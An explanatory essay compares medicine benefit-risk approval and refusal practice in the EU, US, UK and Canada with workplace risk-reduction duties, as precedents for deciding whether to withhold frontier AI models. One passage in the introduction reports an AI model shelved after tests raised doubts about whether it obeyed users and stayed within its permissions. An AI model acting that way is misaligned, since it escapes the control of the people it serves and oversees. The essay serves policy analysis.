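# Refusing a medicine and withholding a frontier AI model: benefit-risk decisions compared with the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable

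## What do medicine regulators decide, and why compare it with releasing an AI model?

A medicine regulator is a public authority that decides whether a company may sell a medicine, and for which patients. In most countries a new medicine needs a marketing authorization (called approval in the United States), which is official permission to sell it for stated uses. Each authorization covers at least one indication, meaning a disease and the group of patients who may take the medicine for it. The regulator judges the benefit-risk balance, which is whether the medicine's good effects outweigh its harms in that indication. A rule that bars a company from selling a medicine unless it can show that they do is a benefit-risk gate.

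Since 2023, scientists, companies and officials have proposed requiring similar approval before the most capable AI models are released, usually based on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system. UK workplace safety law, which generally doesn't require advance approval, offers another approach. Both are relevant to AI companies, which have begun to face the choice of whether to release a model they have already built.

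### From the laboratory to the dossier

Suppose a company has found a molecule that may help people with heart failure. The odds are against it. The European Medicines Agency estimates in its online guide, *From lab to patient timeline*, that companies, doctors and academics investigate tens of thousands of substances every year, but only a small number look promising enough to test in patients.

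The company first tests the molecule in the laboratory and in animals, mainly to learn how toxic it is and at what dose. In the United States, the regulator's control starts years before the drug can be sold, because the company must apply to the FDA before giving it to anyone. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application must include the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the plan for each trial and the results of any earlier use in humans. FDA reviewers have 30 days to look for unreasonable risks to the volunteers. They can delay or stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold, but they rarely do; more often they suggest improvements and let the company proceed.

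Trials in people normally run through three phases, each larger than the last. The figures below come from the same FDA guide.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Length | What researchers want to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | What dose the body tolerates; acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about side effects; early signs of efficacy | About 33% |
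| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps a specific group of patients; rarer and slower side effects | About 25–30% |

The shares in the last column, multiplied together, imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 complete phase 3 successfully. Companies abandon most of the others before a regulator decides whether to approve them.

Regulators rely most on phase 3 trials. Researchers typically compare patients who take the drug with a control group who take a dummy pill or an existing treatment, to distinguish the drug's effect from the ordinary course of the disease. A trial on which the application rests is called a pivotal trial. From the 1960s, the FDA's standard was two pivotal trials. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders, Prasad and Makary, made one the norm in an article titled *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option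 for FDA Approval*. The change was smaller than it sounds because Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus supporting evidence in 1997, and many recent drugs had reached the market that way, as BioPharma Dive pointed out.

A badly designed trial can leave a regulator unable to judge even a good drug, so companies may ask for advice on their plans beforehand. The advice binds neither the company nor the regulator. A 2015 analysis cited by EMA found that two out of three development programmes submitted for advice were unsuitable for a later assessment of benefits and risks. After the advice, developers changed 63% of those trials, adopting a better measure of effectiveness or a more appropriate comparison treatment.

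If the heart failure drug gets through all this, the company assembles a dossier describing how it makes the medicine, what the medicine did in laboratory studies, what benefits and side effects patients experienced, how the company will manage the risks, and what doctors and patients will read on the label and leaflet. EMA estimates that research and development takes around 8 to 15 years and the evaluation that follows takes roughly one year.

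### Who decides

In the European Union, EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use gives advice on new medicines, and a separate body makes the decisions. The committee's members draw on teams of assessors from the national agencies. Two members from different countries lead the work on each new medicine and examine the dossier independently of each other. A second EMA committee, specializing in drug safety, reviews the company's plan for managing risks.

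EUPATI's *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)*, a course for patients and their representatives, sets out the timetable. The assessment may take up to 210 days, but the clock stops while the company answers questions. The committee sends its first list of questions at day 120, and the company generally takes three to six months to reply. There is usually a second list at day 180, which takes another one to three months to answer. By day 210 the committee decides whether to recommend authorization and under what conditions of use. Its members reach a consensus in 90% of cases, according to EMA, and decide the rest by majority. A medicine cannot be authorized if the company has failed to resolve a major objection, whether about the manufacture, the design of the trials, the size of the benefit or the severity of the side effects.

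The committee's opinion then goes to the European Commission, the EU's executive, because EMA cannot authorize medicines itself. The Commission grants or refuses the authorization within 67 days, and its decision is legally binding across the EU. The EU is now reforming the legislation behind this procedure. The new acts appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enter into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028.

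In the United States, the FDA both reviews the evidence, using its own physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists, and decides whether to approve the drug. Its answer often falls between approval and refusal. UF Biotility's *Drug development overview*, a teaching text from the University of Florida, explains that the FDA may ask the company to settle remaining questions from existing data or may require additional studies. The company then decides whether to carry on, and it can also appeal. The United Kingdom left the EU's system after Brexit, and its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency now assesses applications and grants or refuses them, with advice from an independent expert body, the Commission on Human Medicines.

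A positive decision means that the regulator judges the benefits to exceed the harms for the patients in the indication as a whole. The doctor and patient still judge whether the drug suits that patient. EMA and the national authorities monitor a medicine for as long as it is on sale, because a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 20,000. EMA does not consider price. National health systems decide whether the heart failure drug is worth what the company charges for it.

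### How the gate arose

Regulators used to have less power. In 1960, American law required a manufacturer to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that the German firm Chemie Grünenthal had developed and that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. It looked like an easy case because Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug (Clarke, *50 Years Ago*, FDA). Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate, and she kept refusing approval as the company sent more material and continued to press her (FDA,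 *Frances Oldham Kelsey*).

About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to clusters of severe birth defects, including hands and feet that grew directly from the shoulders and hips. The FDA estimates that the drug harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. WETA puts the number of American children at 17. The American cases occurred because Richardson-Merrell had given samples to doctors while its application was pending, and because some women had obtained the drug abroad.

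Kelsey had refused to accept poor evidence for the drug, but she had not predicted the birth defects. When approval depends on a benefit-risk decision, a regulator can keep a product off the market for poor evidence alone, without proving harm, because the company has to prove its case.

The scandal helped push a pending bill through Congress, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required every new drug application to contain substantial evidence that the drug was effective for its stated use, as well as proof of safety, which was already required, according to an FDA interview for the *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. They also ended approval by default, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it. The main reform concerned efficacy, even though thalidomide was a failure of safety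 and Kelsey had stopped it with the existing safety rule. But requiring companies to prove a drug's benefit allowed the regulator to ask whether that benefit justified the harm.

### The duty in workplace safety law

The UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires the employer or operator who runs a hazardous activity (the duty-holder) to reduce the risk to workers and the public until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under a test set by the courts, the duty-holder must adopt every further safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The duty lasts as long as the activity does, and the duty-holder does not have to show that the activity brings any benefit.

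### Withholding a frontier model

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so today's frontier models will soon be ordinary. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add in *An FDA for AI?* that such systems usually cost more to develop than other AI, have both harmful and beneficial uses, and pose risks to society that cannot be explained by any one user's conduct.

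Withholding a trained model means not releasing it to the public, temporarily or permanently, though some people may still use it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and the company limited access to a handful of partner companies, as Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) reported. Later that year OpenAI shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it obeyed users and stayed within its permissions, according to *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

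Cases like these have made the comparison with medicines popular. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said in May 2026 that the administration was studying an order under which companies would release certain models only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar proposal in a podcast interview reported by IT之家. He argued that a drug's maker has to convince the FDA before selling it, with work that costs about a billion dollars, and that AI should face a requirement at least as demanding.

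Medicine regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks. Every medicine has risks, so no regulator finds one safe without qualification, and a cancer drug that makes most patients ill may still be approved if it prolongs their lives. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime for AI that would balance risks and benefits in this way. Carpenter and Ezell, who quote his proposal, define the FDA's method as approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The need for approval also leads the firm to test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself.

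US arrangements for AI have so far provided more testing than power to block a release. By May 2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, under agreements with the developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes the later joint commitment between the White House and leading AI companies as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval a deeply flawed way to govern such a fast-moving technology, though it concedes that the FDA at least follows an established process.

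The debate over an "FDA for AI" is mostly about who should have the power to stop a release, but whoever decides also needs a test to apply. A company or an official could treat a frontier model as a regulator treats the heart failure drug, and withhold it unless somebody shows that its benefits outweigh its risks. Or they could treat withholding as a safety measure, like better filters or closer monitoring, which the company must adopt unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Which is the better precedent for deciding to withhold a model?

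## On what grounds can a medicine be refused, and how often does it happen?

A regulator can refuse the heart failure drug only on grounds set out in legislation. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom word their lists of grounds differently, but each list amounts to a test of whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

### The legal tests

Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) lists the grounds for refusing a medicine in the EU. Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists them for the US, and regulation 58 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 lists them for the UK. The table shows when the regulator must refuse under each.

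| Subject | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | The balance of risk and benefit is not favourable | No separate ground | The authority does not think that the positive effects outweigh the risks to patients or the public |
| Efficacy | The applicant has not sufficiently substantiated it | There is no substantial evidence of the claimed effect | The applicant has not established it |
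| Safety | Part of the balance | The tests are inadequate, show the drug to be unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or the FDA has too little information to tell | Part of the balance |
| Manufacture | The composition is not as declared | Methods, facilities or controls cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity | The composition is not as described |
| Paperwork | The particulars or documents do not comply with the directive | Patent information is missing, or the labelling is false or misleading | The application breaks the rules on its content |

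The American list of grounds for refusing a drug does not include the balance of benefits and risks. It lists safety and efficacy separately, but the FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on the label. In 2012 Congress told the agency to use a structured framework to weigh benefits and risks, but said this did not change the criteria for approval.

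Article 26 binds the national authorities. Medicines that go through EMA fall under a parallel EU regulation, number 726/2004. Under its shorter test, the Commission must refuse a medicine if the applicant has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated its quality, safety or efficacy.

All of these laws put the burden of proof on the applicant. Suppose that in the phase 3 trial of the heart failure drug, 90 of the 1,500 people who take it die, compared with 100 of the 1,500 who take a placebo. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The company has therefore not shown that the drug works, and the regulator has to refuse it even though nobody has proved it useless. Under the American statute, the FDA must also refuse a drug when it has too little information to tell whether it is safe. The applicant is also responsible for the accuracy of everything it submits.

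Once a ground applies, the regulator must refuse the medicine. Article 26 provides that the authorization "shall be refused", and section 505(d) also makes refusal mandatory. A regulator may not approve an unproven drug out of sympathy for patients or to help a local manufacturer. It uses its discretion earlier, when it judges whether the evidence is sufficient and the benefit-risk balance is favourable.

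Legislators have relaxed the rule by creating routes to authorization for medicines with less complete evidence. In 2025 EMA's committee recommended eight medicines for conditional authorization, which is open to medicines that address an unmet medical need and requires the company to complete the data later. It recommended two more for authorization under exceptional circumstances, which applies when full data cannot be collected, for instance because very few people have the disease.

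The EU's list is also closed, because Article 126 of the directive bars authorities from refusing, suspending or revoking an authorization on any ground that the directive does not contain. Those grounds do not include price or the fact that the market already has enough similar products. The American statute has much the same effect, because the FDA must approve a drug if it finds that none of the main grounds applies.

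The closed list protects companies from arbitrary refusal, but it also limits the regulator to the harms legislators anticipated. If lawmakers copied it for AI and named only the benefits and risks to a model's users, the regulator could not block a model on the ground that it might put translators out of work.

Directive (EU) 2026/2649, which the European Parliament approved on 25 November 2026, will replace the 2001 directive and lengthen the EU's list of grounds for refusal. Most of the new provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European research network for children's medicines. Until then, authorities will keep applying Article 26 of the 2001 directive.

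The Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (February 2026) contains the final compromise text. It keeps the grounds about benefit-risk balance and composition but widens the efficacy ground, so that a national authority must refuse a medicine if the applicant has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated its quality, safety or efficacy. This test already applies to medicines that go through EMA. Failure to prove safety will be a separate ground for refusal, whereas the 2001 directive considers safety only as part of the benefit-risk balance. The text also adds grounds for non-compliant labelling and, with exceptions, for an inadequate assessment of environmental risks.

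### Refusals and withdrawals in the EU

Formal refusals are rare. EMA's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026) records 104 positive opinions and seven negative ones, so the agency's committee turned down about 6% of the medicines it gave an opinion on. The seven included treatments for Alzheimer's disease, Huntington's disease, Duchenne muscular dystrophy (a fatal muscle-wasting disease) and two rare blood cancers. The committee found that the companies had not justified approval, even though patients with these diseases badly need treatments.

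The 6% refusal rate is a little low because it includes generics and biosimilars, which are copies of medicines already on sale. They received 51 of the 104 positive opinions. A company that makes a copy mainly has to show that it matches the original, and it usually succeeds. Since 2005 the committee has approved 165 of the 181 biosimilars it has assessed. Without the copies, there were 53 positive opinions to compare with the seven refusals.

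Companies withdraw many more applications than are refused. EMA's January report counts 22 withdrawals in 2025, while *Human medicines*, the annual report's chapter on medicines for people, counts 20. The annual report includes only withdrawals made before the committee adopted an opinion. The January report sets no such limit, so its two extra cases may be later withdrawals, but EMA does not explain the difference. On either count, about one in five of the applications that ended in an opinion or a withdrawal that year failed.

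Most of these withdrawals amount to refusals. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* (Hitsch and Seifert, 2026) examined all 330 withdrawals that EMA published between 2006 and 2024. In 288 cases (87%), the committee was not recommending authorization when the company withdrew, because it did not find convincing evidence that the medicine's benefits outweighed its risks. In another 25, the committee had not finished its review. Companies withdrew after a positive opinion in only 16 cases, mostly for strategic or economic reasons. About a quarter of the 330 applications concerned changes to medicines already on the market, so the total overstates the number of new products that failed.

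In their withdrawal letters, 72% of companies gave EMA's evaluation as the reason and 15% gave marketing strategy. Withdrawing does not keep the objections secret, because EMA publishes a question-and-answer summary and usually an assessment report.

The two lists of questions that the committee sends during its review give the company plenty of warning. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) traces 31 applications for new medicines that companies withdrew between 2021 and 2025. One company withdrew before the first list arrived, for commercial reasons after a takeover. Nine withdrew without answering the first list, one withdrew after answering it, and the other 20 withdrew after day 180, when the second list is due. Ten of those 20 had also answered the second list, and they spent an average of 536 days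 in the procedure before withdrawing. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers work for a consultancy that advises applicants, which gives them an interest in showing that companies apply too early, but the dates come from public documents.

### Refusals in the United States

American law entitles a company to a hearing before the FDA formally refuses its drug, but few cases go that far. When the FDA decides against an application, it usually sends a complete response letter stating that it will not approve the application in its current form. The letter lists the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them, as FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains. The company can then resubmit, withdraw or ask for the hearing.

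Counted this way, refusal is common in the United States. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs, 2000–2012* (2014), Sacks and colleagues at the FDA followed 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients. The FDA approved 151 of them, or half, at the first attempt and another 71 after one or more resubmissions, bringing the total to 74%. The other 80 had not won approval by the end of the study. Because these figures are more than a decade old, they illustrate how the system works but are not a reliable guide to current approval rates.

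Before reviewing an application, the FDA takes up to 60 days to check whether it is complete enough to assess, and can refuse to file it if it is not. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) used the agency's internal database to count these refusals from 2008 to 2017. The FDA refused to file 98 of 2,475 applications (4.0%), including 6.2% of new drug applications and 1.9% of applications for new uses of drugs already on sale. Five applications received two refusal letters, making 103 letters in total. In 27 of them, the FDA noted that the company had not followed the agency's earlier advice, most often about trial design.

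An applicant who disagrees can insist on a full review, which the FDA calls filing over protest. Four companies did so, and the FDA approved none of their drugs.

Until recently the public rarely saw why the FDA had refused a drug, because the agency kept its letters on unapproved drugs confidential and companies chose what to reveal. A 2015 analysis by FDA researchers, which the agency cited when it began to publish the letters, found that when companies announced that the FDA had not approved a drug, they left out 85% of its concerns about safety and efficacy. They also left out the FDA's call for a new clinical trial in about 40% of the cases where it had made one. Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to file an application. Chahal and colleagues found that they disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters, and 5% of the reasons in them.

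In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. In September it announced the release of 89 more, on pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release new letters promptly. The policy still lacks a firm legal basis. In Craven (2026), *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, the legal scholar Gabriela Lenarczyk noted that the agency has requested explicit statutory authority, and proposed a fixed deadline for publishing each letter with a short neutral summary.

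An AI company that chooses to withhold a model knows why it did so and decides how much of the explanation to publish. Before July 2025, American drug companies were in the same position when a medicine was refused.

### Canada, and why the rates differ

*New drug submissions in Canada* (Lexchin, 2023) covers every new active substance that Health Canada, the national regulator, considered between December 2015 and December 2022. Health Canada approved 257 of 272, or 94%, and rejected two. Companies withdrew the other 13, in 11 cases after the regulator had found deficiencies that would have prevented approval.

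The American figure of 50% and the Canadian figure of 94% are not directly comparable, so they do not show that Canada is twice as lenient. The American figure counts the FDA's first answer, while the Canadian one leaves out any objection that the company settled during the review. Companies may also apply to Canada later, when they have more experience. When the FDA had approved a drug that later failed in Canada, its approval typically came more than a year before the Canadian application ended.

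Lexchin also checked what happened elsewhere to the 15 drugs that failed in Canada. The FDA had reviewed seven of them and approved all seven. The EMA had reviewed ten. It approved six and rejected two, and companies withdrew the other two. In four of the American cases and two of the European ones, the regulators had seen similar information but reached different results. Lexchin suggests that regulatory culture may explain part of these differences.

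Lexchin's sample cannot show which regulator is stricter, because it includes only drugs that had failed in Canada, so any disagreement would make the other regulators look more lenient. Other studies that Lexchin cites found disagreement in both directions. EMA refused five drugs that the FDA had approved between 2017 and 2020, and the FDA initially rejected, on safety grounds, 12 of 37 drugs with novel mechanisms that Europe or Canada had approved first. The written grounds for refusal are similar everywhere, but they leave much to the judgement of those applying them.

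### What the regulators object to

A regulator may refuse a medicine because it thinks the harms are too great, or because it cannot tell from the evidence whether the medicine works. Canada's two rejections illustrate the difference. Volanesorsen, a treatment for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, caused unpredictable and severe falls in patients' platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Health Canada concluded that the risks and uncertainties outweighed the evidence of benefit. The other product combined two drugs for vertigo. Health Canada rejected it because the company had not shown that its scale for rating vertigo was valid, so good scores were weak evidence that the product worked.

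Missing or unconvincing evidence is the more common problem. Hitsch and Seifert coded 1,040 objections and comments that EMA made on the 330 withdrawn applications. Doubts about efficacy made up 34% of them and concerns about patient safety 14%. Another 24% were questions still open when the company withdrew its application.

Pennings and colleagues got a similar result with a smaller and more recent sample. They coded 16 refusals of new medicines between 2021 and 2025, along with 31 withdrawn applications. All 16 refusals involved clinical objections. The committee objected to the evidence of efficacy in 13 and to safety in eight, with some medicines failing on both. Manufacturing problems contributed to four refusals. They were more frequent among the withdrawn applications, affecting 15 of the 31, but trial design (23) and evidence of efficacy (20) were still more common problems. Efficacy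 often remained in doubt because a trial was badly designed.

Manufacturing problems can hold up even an excellent drug. If a company's factory cannot produce consistent batches, the company can fix the process without giving the drug to more patients. Chahal and colleagues found 644 separate reasons in the FDA's refuse-to-file letters, typically four per letter. Of these reasons, 30% concerned safety or efficacy, 19% concerned manufacturing or quality control, and about 16% were legal or organizational faults in the application. Most of the rest were other scientific gaps, for instance in the animal studies.

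The complete response letters should in time allow a better breakdown, but those published so far are not a representative sample. According to the FDA, most letters concern safety and efficacy, manufacturing, or bioequivalence, which is whether a product delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the body as the one it copies, but its July 2025 announcement gave no count for each. The letters in that batch all concerned drugs that the FDA had since approved, so they over-represent problems that companies can solve. The September batch is skewed the other way. It covers applications that companies had withdrawn or that were still pending, and the FDA described all of those letters as detailing deficiencies in safety and effectiveness.

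Sacks and colleagues avoided this bias by including every drug that the FDA did not approve at the first attempt during their study period. Of these 151 drugs, 89 had deficiencies in efficacy and 80 in safety, and many had both. Some companies had not settled on a dose. Others had measured an effect that meant little to patients, or got inconsistent results across trials.

So a refusal seldom means that the regulator found the medicine does more harm than good. If a regulator of AI models worked the same way, most of its refusals would probably be because the company's tests were missing, badly designed or inconclusive.

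### After a refusal

A company may apply again after a refusal, and many do. The route back differs between the United States and Europe.

In the United States, the company can fix the deficiencies and resubmit. Depending on the letter, this may mean correcting the label, refitting a factory or running another trial that takes years. Of the 151 drugs that failed at the first attempt in the study by Sacks and colleagues, 71 later succeeded, with a median delay of 435 days. Applications that the FDA had refused even to file did less well. Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98, and the FDA had approved 38 of those by July 2019, a median of 784 days after the original submission. For another 37, the company had sent nothing back, though typically about six years had passed since the refusal.

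Canada also allows companies to apply again. The maker of finerenone, a drug for kidney disease, withdrew its submission in 2021 after Health Canada found uncertainties in the main trial, and later won approval with a new submission.

In the EU, a company can ask the same committee to re-examine a negative opinion. It must make the request within 15 days of the opinion and has up to 60 days to submit its detailed grounds. The committee then has 60 days to decide. Under EU law, the committee can consider only the scientific data it had the first time. The company can therefore argue that the committee misread the evidence, or propose a narrower use for the medicine, but it must make a fresh application if it wants to submit results from a new trial.

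The committee sometimes reverses a negative opinion after re-examination. In 2025 it gave a negative opinion on Rezurock, a medicine for chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which donor cells attack a transplant patient's organs. The company asked for a re-examination, which was still under way at the end of the year, and in January 2026 the committee changed its opinion to positive. Rezurock is still among the seven refusals for 2025, so EMA's yearly figures for refusals can include medicines that the committee later recommends.

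How often companies win this way is harder to establish. Pennings and colleagues studied 16 refusals, but they included only medicines that remained unauthorized, so a success like Rezurock could not have been in their sample. Companies requested a re-examination after 12 of the refusals. Seven of those cases ended in a second refusal and five in a withdrawal.

The American data suggest that a refusal is more likely to last when it concerns efficacy. In the study by Sacks and colleagues, the FDA had found deficiencies in efficacy in 39% of the refused drugs it later approved and 76% of those it never approved. Safety problems were about equally common in the two groups (52% and 54%). A company can often answer a safety objection by excluding the patients most at risk or by adding tests and warnings. If the trials did not show that the drug works, the company usually has to run another one,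 which may also fail.

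## How do regulators judge whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks?

Before approving a drug, a regulator must decide whether it works and whether its benefits outweigh its harms, which are rarely measured in the same units. The FDA and EMA each have a standard format for setting out the comparison, but the decision still depends on human judgement.

### The steps of the judgement

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance for companies, describes the form the agency's reviewers fill in. Its four rows cover the disease, the treatments already available, the drug's benefit, and the drug's risks and how to manage them. In each row, reviewers enter the evidence and its gaps in one column and their conclusions in another. They then write an overall conclusion.

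Regulators first consider the disease, because a side effect that is tolerable in one illness may be intolerable in another. For the heart failure drug, reviewers would ask how many patients die or end up in hospital, how quickly they decline and what they can no longer do. The FDA tolerates less risk from preventive medicines because the people who take them may be healthy.

The FDA next considers existing treatments. If patients already have several safer drugs, it is less likely to accept a new one with serious side effects. It may accept more risk when there is no other treatment, or when the new drug helps patients who do not respond to existing ones.

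The reviewers then look at the size of the benefit. The FDA asks companies to report it in both relative and absolute terms, because either figure alone can mislead. A drug that cuts deaths from 2 to 1 per 1,000 patients halves the risk, and so does a drug that cuts them from 200 to 100, but the second saves a hundred times as many lives. What the trial measured also matters. A better blood test result, unlike longer survival, is valuable only if it leads to better health. A few patients may also gain a great deal even when the average benefit is modest.

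The estimate of the benefit comes with a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the trial's results. The method for calculating a 95% interval captures the true value 95% of the time. The interval does not account for other sources of uncertainty, such as many patients dropping out or the trial excluding the frail patients who will later take the drug.

For each harm, the reviewers consider how often it occurs, how severe it is, whether it is reversible and whether doctors can predict or prevent it. They also consider timing, because side effects may begin at once while the benefit takes years to arrive. Painkillers have an advantage here because patients soon know whether the drug helps and can stop taking it if it does not.

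Finally, the reviewers ask whether conditions of use, such as a lower dose, a warning or a narrower group of patients, would make the benefits outweigh the risks. A company strengthens its case if it has tested such measures in its trials, because the FDA treats untested ones as a source of uncertainty.

The agency may accept more uncertainty about a drug for a serious illness that has no good treatment, and it may accept smaller trials for a rare disease. But the company must still supply substantial evidence that the drug works.

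The FDA would refuse a drug that did more harm than good across the intended patients as a group, even if some patients were willing to take the risk, unless there were a way to identify those who would benefit. Companies can survey patients about the trade-offs they would accept, and the FDA considers the answers, but a survey cannot replace evidence that the drug works.

### EMA's effects table

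European regulators used to publish little of their reasoning. *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (Kouroumalis, 2017), a presentation to industry, reproduced part of the 1995 opinion on the cancer drug docetaxel, in which the committee's members agreed that the application contained "sufficient clinical data to support clinical safety and efficacy". A reader could not tell from this how much benefit they saw or what harm they weighed against it.

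EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project update work package 5 effects table pilot* describes how the committee tried out a short table of the main benefits and risks from January to May 2013. This effects table is now a standard part of the committee's reports. Each row gives one effect, the result in each treatment group, and a note on the strength of the evidence. EMA's template for assessors, *CHMP assessment report* (2025), limits the table to fewer than ten effects, preferably fewer than seven, in order of importance. Assessors must not count an effect twice, for instance by listing it for all patients and again for a subgroup.

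The template also separates facts from opinions. Assessors first report the effects without phrases such as "greatly improved". In a later section, they say how much each effect matters to patients and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The two lead members write these judgements separately, and the committee then agrees on a common position. EMA asks them to put numbers on the trade-offs "if possible".

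The effects table might show how many heart attacks a drug prevents and how many cases of kidney damage it causes. It has no column for weights, so it doesn't show how many cases of kidney damage would cancel out the benefit of preventing one heart attack.

### Scoring an invented stroke drug

In multi-criteria scoring, assessors list the outcomes that matter, give each a weight, multiply each weight by the size of the effect, and add up the results. *Quantitative Benefit-Risk Assessment in Medical Product Decision Making* (Tervonen, Veldwijk and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "quantitative benefit-risk assessment" for techniques that include explicit weights in a formal analysis.

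A hypothetical drug prevents strokes by making blood less likely to clot. For every 1,000 patients who take it, it prevents 30 strokes but causes 12 major bleeds and one death. The assessors give a stroke a weight of 1, a major bleed 0.5 and a death 3, which means they consider a major bleed half as bad as a stroke and a death three times as bad. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit is wide, and at its low end the drug prevents only 8 strokes.

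| Effect per 1,000 patients | Weight | Score at the best estimate | Score at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented: 30, or 8 at the low end | 1 | +30 | +8 |
| Major bleeds caused: 12 | 0.5 | −6 | −6 |
| Deaths caused: 1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Net score | | +21 | −1 |

At the best estimate of the drug's effects, the choice of weights hardly affects the conclusion. Some people would consider a death much worse than three strokes, but doubling the weight of a death to 6 would still give the drug a score of +18. For the benefits and harms to cancel out, the assessors would have to raise that weight to 24, or keep the other weights and count each major bleed as worse than two strokes.

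At the low end, a small change in the weights reverses the result. If a major bleed counts for 0.4 instead of 0.5, the score rises from −1 to +0.2. So two assessors who agree on every fact about the drug could disagree about whether to approve it.

How the regulator treats uncertainty matters even more. The harms add up to 9 points, so the drug does more good than harm if it prevents more than nine strokes. Suppose the confidence interval runs from 8 to 52 strokes prevented, and treat the uncertainty as a bell curve centred on the best estimate of 30. There is then about a 3% chance that the drug prevents fewer than nine. A regulator who goes by the best estimate would approve the drug, but one who requires the benefits to outweigh the harms even at the low end of the interval would refuse it.

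The trial cannot show which of these rules is right. The stricter rule makes more sense if patients already have a good alternative, because they lose little by waiting for better evidence. If they have none, refusing the medicine probably leads to 30 more strokes per 1,000 patients to avoid a small chance of slight net harm.

The harm rates are also uncertain, though the calculation treats them as exact. If 1,500 patients took the drug in the trial, a rate of one death per 1,000 is based on one or two deaths. A careful analysis would vary the harm rates as well as the benefit.

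### Why regulators seldom rely on a score

The FDA says benefit-risk assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment" and considers a written assessment adequate in many cases. It accepts formal scoring as additional information but does not let the result determine the decision. An EMA working group likewise recommended a "structured and mainly qualitative approach" in its *Report CHMP working group benefit-risk assessment models and methods*.

 

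The stroke drug was easy to score because it had few outcomes, and assessors could count the patients affected by each. Most real dossiers are harder to score. One benefit may come from a large trial and another from a laboratory measure that may not predict better health. Patients, doctors and officials may disagree about the weights, and assessors have no number to enter for a harm that nobody has yet observed. Scoring can also hide a legal problem. A drug with very mild side effects might get a positive score from a small and doubtful benefit, but the law requires the company to prove that benefit first.

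Scoring is still useful because assessors must state their weights. A critic can change a weight and see whether the decision changes, and a divided committee can find out whether its members disagree about the evidence or about what matters to patients. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project work package 4 report* suggests that a model could help monitor medicines in complex or marginal cases, since assessors could add new data as they arrive. For the stroke drug, scoring would show that the committee needs to argue about the weights only if it doubts the best estimate.

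### Harms that trials are too small to reveal

A drug may cause liver failure even if none of the 3,000 patients who take it in a trial suffers it. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, each patient would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding liver failure, and the chance that all 3,000 avoided it would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The trial therefore rules out rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but lower rates remain possible.

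If a harm has a true rate p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When a harm has not occurred among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n.

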